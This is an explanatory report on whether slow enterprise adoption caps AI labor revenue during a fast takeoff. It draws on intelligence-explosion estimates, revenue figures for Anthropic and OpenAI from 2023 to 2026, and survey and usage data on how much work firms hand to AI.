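# Enterprise adoption lags as a limit on AI labor revenue during a takeoff

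## What does it mean for slow adoption to cap AI revenue during a takeoff?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell, among other things, AI labor, meaning work that AI systems do and that a firm would otherwise pay people to do, such as writing software, answering customers and checking invoices. Their income depends on how good the systems are and how quickly customers reorganize their business to use them. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through firms, but some AI researchers expect AI to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months, a period they call a takeoff. If takeoff is that fast and adoption is that slow, AI companies could have systems able to do most office work while their customers still pay people to do it.

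A software intelligence explosion is the kind of takeoff that could run fastest. AI systems improve AI software (the algorithms, training data and code), and the improved systems then improve it again, all without needing additional chips.

A firm has adopted a technology if it has started using it at all, while usage intensity is how much of the firm's work the technology does. An accounting practice where two partners ask a chatbot about tax rules once a week has adopted AI, but its usage intensity is close to zero. A survey that counts adopters can therefore show a high adoption rate even when AI does very little of the work.

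AI companies usually quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $2 billion in June has a run-rate of $24 billion, even if it earned only $9 billion over the previous twelve months. For a takeoff lasting months, run-rate is more useful than a yearly total, which would mix the months before the takeoff with the months during it. But run-rate is easier to distort, since a one-off payment of $100 million in the chosen month adds $1.2 billion to it.

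### Why a takeoff might last only months

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a better AI model can start working on AI research almost as soon as it exists. A better chip, by contrast, needs a factory, which takes years to build. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing hardware, or compute, could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The larger AI workforce would produce better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again.

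This loop doesn't involve customers. The AI company is the first user of its own systems, knows its workflows better than any outsider does, and can turn research over to AI without a sales cycle. AI's abilities can therefore improve without a matching rise in sales.

The loop could slow down because ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Much of the quantitative work is about the first of these and depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research labor than the next one requires, and slows down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of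 AI research, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

### Forethought's estimates

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 40% chance that it would compress them into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances drop to about 20% and 10%. A "year of progress" here means AI's recent yearly gains from more compute and better software combined. Three such years separate GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT.

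These probabilities are conditional on an AI company internally deploying AI that fully automates AI research, and Davidson and Houlden count time from that deployment. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that nobody then pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risk. They also assume that the compute for research stays constant, which is conservative, and that capabilities keep improving with effective compute (compute adjusted for better software) as they have in recent years. The estimates don't cover when such AI will arrive.

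In the model, automation initially multiplies the speed of software progress by some factor. Davidson and Houlden put this factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, based on surveys of researchers and a simple economic calculation. They assume that software was doubling every three months before automation, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. At the median, the first doubling after automation therefore takes about eleven days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here r is the returns number from above, with a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and p expresses how much extra parallel labor speeds up research, with a median of 0.3. At those medians, each doubling is at first about 3% shorter than the last. The acceleration ends because r falls as software approaches a ceiling, which they place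 6 to 16 years' worth of progress away. They run the model many times with randomly drawn values (a Monte Carlo simulation) and count the runs that contain a fast enough stretch.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to compute, which their model holds constant, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. Software must therefore average six times its recent pace to do this in a year, or eighteen times to do it in four months. They sample the initial speed-up from a log-uniform distribution, and it exceeds six about 60% of the time and eighteen about 20% of the time. So the one-year estimate is very close to what their guess about the initial speed-up would give by itself. At least half of the four-month estimate comes from runs in which progress keeps accelerating after the start.

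That acceleration depends on r, and the median for r is sensitive to the adjustments behind it. The estimate starts at 1.4, measured from computer vision data that the research group Epoch AI analyzed. Two upward adjustments raise it to 4, and three downward ones lower it to 1.2. Without either of the upward adjustments, the median would end below 1, which means progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

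A later paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), examines the slightly different question of whether a self-sustaining acceleration happens at all, and its answer is more cautious. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research that each unit of compute yields, and finds that both must improve fast enough. The share of tasks probably does, but research per unit of compute is barely above the threshold, with returns of 1.07 against a required minimum of 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulated draws. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training stops the process.

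The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which studied how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, moved their forecast dates much earlier in response to the finding. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work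 will exist before 2028.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later and an intelligence explosion remains "far from inevitable". A takeoff lasting months is best treated as a premise here, because it is likely enough to take seriously and is the case in which slow adoption would matter most.

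### Three factors of revenue

An AI company's revenue from AI labor is the product of three quantities:

**revenue = value of the work AI could do × share of that work handed over × share of its value paid to the AI company**

The value of the work is what firms would pay people to do it for a year. The share handed over to AI depends on how many firms adopt it and how heavily they use it. The share paid to the AI company depends on price. For example, a customer that replaces $100 of human work with $20 of AI pays 20%.

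The equation is true by definition and cannot settle anything by itself. It is useful because the factors can move at different speeds. A takeoff raises the value of the work AI could do, and raises it quickly. The claim under study is that the share handed over moves slowly, because firms have to integrate the systems, reorganize around them, check what they produce and satisfy the law. (A model that the company keeps for its own research adds to what AI could do and nothing to sales.)

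Suppose AI can do $1 trillion of work a year, firms hand over 10% of it, and the AI company collects 20% of the value of that work, or $20 billion. A takeoff then raises the work AI can do to $10 trillion a year. Within six months, firms hand over only 2% of the new $9 trillion, or $180 billion of work, on top of the $100 billion already handed over.

| | Before | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
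| Value of work AI could do | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Work handed over | $100 billion (10%) | $280 billion (2.8%) |
| Share of value paid to the AI company | 20% | 20% |
| Revenue, at a yearly rate | $20 billion | $56 billion |

Revenue has risen 2.8-fold while capability has risen tenfold. That is still very fast growth for half a year, so adoption is slow only relative to the technology. The company could not easily close the gap by raising prices. To reach $200 billion on the same $280 billion of work, it would have to collect 71% of the value, and customers would lose most of their reason to switch. Moving more of the old work to AI could help somewhat. Firms had left $900 billion of the original $1 trillion with people, and if they moved another $100 billion of it during the same six months, revenue would reach $76 billion.

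Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff also allow for a delay between what AI can do and what it changes outside the AI companies. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland recounts the AI 2027 scenario, which he co-wrote. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, and the build-up of robots and industry follows the year after. But forecasters also use revenue to gauge capability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) fit a curve on which a leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability, and extend it to estimate when AI will automate coding. They warn that the relation may not hold. It would not hold in the invented case, and anyone who judged capability by revenue would miss most of the takeoff.

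### A ceiling on the level or a limit on growth

A "cap" can be a limit on the level of revenue or on its growth rate. A limit on the level holds however long firms have to adjust. For example, if the law reserved 70% of the $10 trillion for people and competition held the AI company's share of the rest at 20%, its revenue could never exceed $600 billion. A limit on the growth rate only delays revenue from reaching its eventual level. If firms in the invented case ended up handing over 10% of everything AI could do, revenue would still reach $200 billion despite the slow first six months.

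Slow adoption limits how fast AI revenue can grow. It caps the amount of revenue only when there is a deadline, because a company's starting revenue and fastest possible growth determine the most it can be earning by a given date. The length of the takeoff sets that deadline. A two-year adoption lag would hold back nearly all the new revenue in a four-month takeoff, but relatively little of it in a takeoff that lasted a decade.

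The difference matters to a leading company that hopes to widen its lead through sales, because it can't spend the revenue on chips and researchers until customers pay. If most of the money arrives after the takeoff, the company must rely during the takeoff on the compute it already has and whatever investors will advance against future sales. Meanwhile, its rivals have the whole lag to offer the same customers a comparable product.

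## How fast has AI revenue grown compared with earlier technology companies?

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to about $50 billion by September 2026. In *An update on AI's most important number*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) judge that both companies are growing about as fast as, or faster than, any earlier company of their size. Much of this growth came in a burst during the first half of 2026, and both companies have slowed since, at different times.

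### The figures since 2023

Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it had to disclose its finances in October 2026 to list its shares. Its filing gives recognized revenue, which a company records for services it has already delivered. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures through June, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) adds the third quarter from an amended filing. OpenAI is a private company, so outsiders mostly have to rely on a run-rate pieced together from leaks and executives' statements.

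| Period | Anthropic, recognized revenue | Anthropic, run-rate | OpenAI, run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | about $0.1 billion (December) | $2 billion (December) |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $1 billion (December) | about $5.5 billion (December) |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9 billion (December) | about $21 billion (December) |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $30 billion (early April) | about $25 billion (end of March) |
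| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $47 billion (May) | – |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | about $50 billion (end of September) |
| October–November 2026 | – | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

The run-rates vary in quality. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, collected the run-rates Anthropic announced between February and May. The July figure is from a press report cited by You and Bye, and the October figure is from Anthropic's filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run-rates for December 2024, December 2025 and March 2026 are rough because they were calculated by subtracting Anthropic's share from You and Bye's combined totals.

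Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Subtracting the filing's quarterly figures from its half-year and full-year totals gives quarterly growth of 109%, 76% and 48% over the last three quarters of 2025, followed by 132% and 144% in the first two of 2026. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was therefore close to the rate at the end of 2025, but on about eight times the revenue. If growth of 47% a quarter lasted a year, revenue would rise 4.6-fold.

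Even so, Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Its quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third.

### Why the two companies' figures don't match up

Many firms buy AI models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $30, the AI company can book the full $100 as revenue and treat the $30 as a cost (gross booking), or book only the $70 it receives (net booking). You and Bye note that Anthropic books gross and OpenAI books net, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is.

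The difference could be large. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three platforms. If half of its $81 billion run-rate came that way and the platforms kept 30% of it, the run-rate would be about $69 billion under net booking. If they kept 80%, it would be about $49 billion, roughly level with OpenAI. (The 30% and 80% are invented for illustration.) The published figures alone therefore don't show which company is larger. They are a better guide to growth, because gross booking inflates revenue by about the same proportion in every period as long as the platforms' share of sales and their cut stay stable.

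Run-rate revenue has its own problems. It is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a single large bill can inflate it. Willison passes on a consultant's anecdote about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap its employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run-rate. OpenAI instead adds revenue from active subscriptions over a month or a quarter to a yearly projection of customers' usage, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The projection depends on recent usage continuing, which is a strong assumption when customers can stop at any time. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini (2026), who notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies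 sometimes extrapolate from a single day.

Sceptics doubted Anthropic's revenue announcements during the spring, and Willison replied that the accounts would soon show whether the figures were right. The figures were largely right. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year, close to the $47 billion Anthropic had announced in May, in the middle of that quarter. OpenAI's estimated run-rates can be checked in a similar way for only one quarter, and they are consistent with its reported revenue. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* cites a report that OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $23 billion a year, which lies between its estimated run-rates at the start and end of that quarter.

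When revenue grows this fast, even an accurate run-rate is far above the money received over the past year. Anthropic booked $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and its run-rate one month later was $81 billion.

### How long earlier companies took

Epoch AI found seven US companies in the past fifty years whose yearly sales grew from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years each, and Google took ten. Moderna, the vaccine maker, and Cheniere Energy, a gas exporter, reached $10 billion quickly but have yet to pass $40 billion. Epoch AI ran the search to judge a forecast, attributed to OpenAI, that the company's yearly sales would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. At the time, that looked more than twice as fast as the record.

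Anthropic is now on course to beat the record by more than that. Its revenue over the preceding twelve months first passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If its sales stayed at October's level, it would book $81 billion over the following year. That would take it most of the way from $10 billion to $100 billion in about a year and a half.

The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic books revenue gross, which raises its total, and its customers could cut their spending before the year ended. Tesla also had to build factories before it could sell more cars, while an AI company can serve new customers from rented data centers. But even if the true figure were half as large, no company in Epoch AI's search would have come close to matching it.

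The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown much faster than is usual for large technology companies. You and Bye write that a technology company with over $1 billion in sales very rarely more than doubles them in a year, and that mature technology giants have recently grown 20–30% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic combined grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual pace of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. You and Bye prefer the combined figure because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and adding the two removes most of that effect.

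Early 2026 is the most informative period for judging whether slow adoption holds revenue back. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $47 billion in May, a fivefold increase in less than five months. Firms completed whatever steps they had to take before spending that money within those months.

### Who pays, and for what

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses that pay by usage accounted for $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or about 80%. These customers can spend more without negotiating a new contract, and they can cut back just as easily, often with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than one quarter's revenue.

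Most of Anthropic's revenue growth probably came from existing customers. Rijo notes that the company's filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier, counting those who left, now spend nine times as much in total as they did then. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. If the retention measure covers all of its customers, existing customers accounted for roughly 70% of the increase, so their increased usage contributed more than new adoption.

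AI is still a tiny part of large companies' budgets. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried reports that in the third quarter this group spent less than 0.1% of its total expenses on Anthropic. If it spent ten times as much, that would still be less than 1% of its expenses.

A few customers account for much of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest brought in about 25% of it during the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the filing puts total revenue for those months at $33.2 billion, so the five customers brought in about $8 billion. In 2025, two customers accounted for 12% each, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). The filing does not name them, but some investors have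 guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that offer Claude alongside rival models. If the guess is right, much of Anthropic's revenue depends on how many programmers choose Claude over the other models in those tools.

Coding certainly provides a large share of Anthropic's revenue, though the exact share is unclear. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed a run-rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic's total that month was $14 billion, so Claude Code alone made up at least 18%. That figure excludes revenue from programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. If the two large customers of 2025 are coding tools and kept their share, adding them would bring coding to around 40%.

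Some of the revenue isn't payment for AI labor in any ordinary sense. Anthropic says 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its terms of use. Fried writes that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which a rival queries a model an enormous number of times to train its own.

### One jump or a series of them

You and Bye offer two interpretations of the acceleration in 2026. One is that it was a single jump. On this view, coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, programmers adopted them quickly, and growth will now slow as it does in other maturing industries.

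They compare this to the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, when its main product was a language model that few people outside the industry used. ChatGPT then took its revenue run-rate past $1 billion in 2023, and growth fell to about threefold in 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two models to OpenAI's run-rate, one with a constant growth rate and one whose growth rate changes once. The second model fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and placed the change at the end of 2023. OpenAI's run-rate grew 13.8-fold a year before that date and 3.2-fold a year from then until August 2025.

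On the other reading, AI revenue is a stack of S-curves. A new product usually spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off once most of the likely buyers have it. If each new capability opens a market and starts its own curve, total revenue can keep growing quickly even though each curve flattens. You and Bye suggest that the next curve might start with agents that can carry out large projects, or with agents that can automate white-collar work outside coding.

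Anthropic's quarterly figures fit the second reading slightly better than the yearly totals do. Its quarterly growth rate fell steadily through 2025, from 109% to 48%, as it would in the upper part of an S-curve, but then nearly tripled. Counting the one that came with ChatGPT's launch, this was the second burst in about three years, which makes it harder to treat as a one-time jump. Two cases give little basis for predicting when a third might come or whether it will be as large.

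AI revenue can keep growing through progress for as long as models improve, but growth from diffusion, the spread of existing models, slows after a few years. You and Bye expect that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, diffusion alone would still increase revenue for a while. They add that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then freezes, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. If AI revenue instead tripled every year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that growth must either slow within that time or transform the economy, and they don't offer it as a forecast.

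### The slowdown in late 2026

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, while OpenAI's sped up. Landymore reports that OpenAI grew 50% between the second and third quarters, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, describes as an acceleration. OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about that at the end of November, some 20% below its internal target.

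Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have picked up again in October. If its run-rate is the latest month's revenue times 12, it earned about $5.4 billion in July and $6.75 billion in October. The quarterly total leaves an average of about $5.8 billion for August and September. Revenue would then have risen slowly over the summer and jumped in October, which fits the "one-month surge" described in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). The July figure is the least reliable of these, since it comes from a press report.

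This alternation suggests competition between the two companies. If businesses in general had run out of uses for AI, both companies should have slowed together, but each slowed while the other sped up. Forlini reports that one of GPT-6.2's early testers told programmers to prefer Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and a firm that pays by usage can act on such advice the same day. Forlini also mentions well-received new models from Google and Amazon, but these can't have had much effect on OpenAI's October revenue, since Google's came out in late November and Amazon's in December.

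But competition between the two doesn't explain why their combined growth slowed, because customers moving their spending from one company to the other wouldn't change the total. Their combined run-rate was about $105 billion in August and $131 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it doubles every six to nine months, depending on the exact date of the August figure. It had doubled in about four months between the end of March and late July. The recent pace is close to that of 2024, before coding agents became popular.

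The people behind the leak about OpenAI blame its revenue shortfall on the reception of its new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI introduced the model in November, but Faisal reports that consumers and businesses were already spending less than the company expected in October, so the model's reception can explain November's shortfall at most. OpenAI points to the parts of its business that are growing, and told Forlini that its enterprise run-rate doubled in the third quarter.

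The effect of price cuts is easier to measure, at least at Anthropic. Nolan quotes the amended filing as saying that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. With the same usage but no price cuts or discounts, third-quarter revenue would have been $17.6 billion and growth 52% instead of 47%. The cuts and discounts therefore account for about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell. The true effect may be smaller, because lower prices probably led customers to use more.

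It is harder to judge whether a shortage of compute limited revenue. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It would hardly have done this if it had capacity to spare, so demand was evidently not its only constraint. But Anthropic also uses compute for research. Kahn puts its first-half spending at $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If customers had been willing to pay for much more, Anthropic could probably have moved some capacity from research to serve them, so any shortage was partly a choice about priorities. A compute shortage is unlikely to have limited OpenAI's revenue, because customers bought less than the company had planned to sell.

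The remaining explanation, saturation among early adopters, matters most for whether adoption limits revenue. Large customers spend less than 0.1% of their expenses on Anthropic, so their budgets are clearly not exhausted. But spending would also be low if programmers had already adopted coding agents and other departments had barely started. Coding revenue would then level off, and revenue from other departments would still be too small to make up for the lost growth. Customers could afford to spend much more but would have no quick way to do so.

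Anthropic's IPO filing warns that revenue will not keep growing at comparable rates and that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe.

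The figures rule out price cuts as the main cause of Anthropic's slowdown and the launch of GPT-6.2 as the cause of OpenAI's weak October. They also make competition a likely reason why the two companies' growth turned in opposite directions. They cannot distinguish between a coding market that is filling up, a compute shortage at Anthropic, and an ordinary pause after an exceptional half-year. Revenue broken down by type of work would help most. If sales outside coding are growing quickly from a small base, a new S-curve may already have begun. If they are flat, firms are finding the rest of their work much harder to hand over than their programming.

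## How many firms use AI, and how much of their work does it do?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and about one in six US employees uses it every day. Surveys of executives give much higher adoption rates. But AI does only a small part of the work in most of these firms. Workers' estimates of the time it saves them come to at least 2–3% of working hours, and around the start of 2026 about nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment or productivity at their firm. AI companies' revenue could still grow this fast because a small number of customers, many of them using AI to write software, spend heavily and keep spending more.

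### What each survey counts

The Census Bureau asks a sample of 1.2 million businesses, in rotating groups, whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the latest share reporting AI use is 25.0% overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages the six survey rounds up to early October and gets 41% for firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21–24% for every size class below 50 employees.

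The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily. Both shares were three percentage points lower in the first quarter, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), which draws on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees.

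The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June about the organizations they work for (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 37% said AI had added anything to its operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. These are shares of respondents, more than a third of whom worked for organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Very few businesses are that large, so the 37% is probably too high for companies in general.

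*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the US workforce.

Ramp, which handles card and expense payments for businesses, uses its payment records to track how many of its customers pay for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers. They also omit free tools and AI features inside other software.

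| Survey | What it counts | What qualifies as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | At least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees | Daily | 16% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |
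| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's customers | Paying for an AI product | over 50% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment | Any AI use | 78% |
| Four-country survey, around the start of 2026 | Firms | Any AI use | 69% |

### Why the figures differ

US firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen. Their high AI adoption rate therefore barely affects the Census Bureau's figure, which counts every firm equally, but largely determines the Atlanta Fed's.

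The Census Bureau found 18% adoption at the end of 2025, and the Atlanta Fed found 78%. Weighting by employment explains only about 14 of the 60 percentage points between them, although Allen considers it the likely main reason for the gap. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census responses by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and the rate rose from 18% to 32%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers the surveys and what they count as use. An executive may count occasional chatbot queries, or feel pressure to say that the firm uses AI. Allen notes that Census respondents may have something more substantial in mind, because the survey used to ask only about AI "in producing goods or services".

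The Census Bureau broadened that question to "any of its business functions" in November 2025, and the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. The new wording raised the rate about as much as actual growth did over the following year. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", so the newest figures may not be fully comparable with those from the summer.

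For a takeoff lasting months, the pace of adoption matters more than its level. The Census rate has risen by about seven percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would rise another three or four in six months. The current rate is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. But many of the remaining firms don't plan to adopt AI. Most non-adopters say it doesn't apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*.

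### How much of the work AI does

Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asks about, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of adopters use it to help employees with their tasks. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The best estimate of the share of work AI does comes from *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. It found that 55% of workers don't use AI even monthly. A third of workers say AI saves them at least one hour a week, including 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more. That 9% accounts for more than half of all hours saved.

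These shares imply a minimum average saving. If the 9% save exactly eight hours each and the other 24% save exactly one, the average across all workers is just under an hour a week, or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The average of the actual answers must be higher, because some people report saving more than the minimum for their group. But people may overestimate how much time a tool saves them, and without the tool, their employer wouldn't necessarily have paid someone else to work those hours.

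### What ChatGPT's usage records show

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. It studied organizations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and manage centrally, between January 2024 and March 2026. All five authors work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. The analysis of who uses the product covered 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages. For the analysis of what people use it for, software sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 of those organizations by task, without any researcher reading them. To see which firms adopt, the study compared 417 US public companies that used the product with 11,784 that did not appear to.

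Large companies adopt first. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had $210 million and 424 employees. Among companies in the same industry and year, those in the top 5% by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely to adopt. After adopting, though, larger companies use the product less per employee.

Adopters had also spent more per employee on management, sales and administration in earlier years, spending that economists treat as a rough measure of organizational capability. This fits the view that firms need such capabilities before they can use AI well. But the association halves and is no longer statistically significant when technology and research-heavy companies are excluded, so it may partly reflect which industries adopted early.

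ChatGPT Enterprise generated seven times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in March 2026 as in June 2025. Usage by firms that were already customers in June 2025 grew about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth. The rest came from firms that joined later.

In early 2026, use accelerated at the same time among old and new customers. If firms mainly needed time to learn how to use the product, the older customers should have accelerated earlier. A more likely explanation is that the product improved, which would mean that some of the apparent delay in adoption is firms waiting for AI that is worth using more. But newer models may also write longer answers, which would raise the token count even if they did no more work.

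Workers across the organization use AI. Six months after the average firm adopted AI, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users and executives about 9%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm. In a given week, more than half of users did some documentation or technical writing with AI, and nearly half did technical digital work with it.

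Chatterji and colleagues can't say what share of a firm's accountants or engineers use ChatGPT, because they don't know how many each firm employs. They also don't see use through personal accounts, other companies' products or OpenAI's API, so a company that uses only Claude counts as a non-adopter. Most importantly, they can't tell from messages and tokens whether anyone used the output or whether it replaced paid work.

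### Effects on jobs and output

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. More than 90% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey saw no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on sales per employee. In Census responses from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% reported no change in employment from AI over six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% reported a decrease. Tabarrok adds that the answers differed little by firm size.

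These are managers' impressions, and a manager who hires one fewer person may not attribute that to AI. Official records avoid this problem. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked Danish workers' answers about chatbots to government records of pay and hours, and found no detectable effect on either through 2024. Their data end before coding agents became widely useful, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of the technology behind the revenue growth of 2026.

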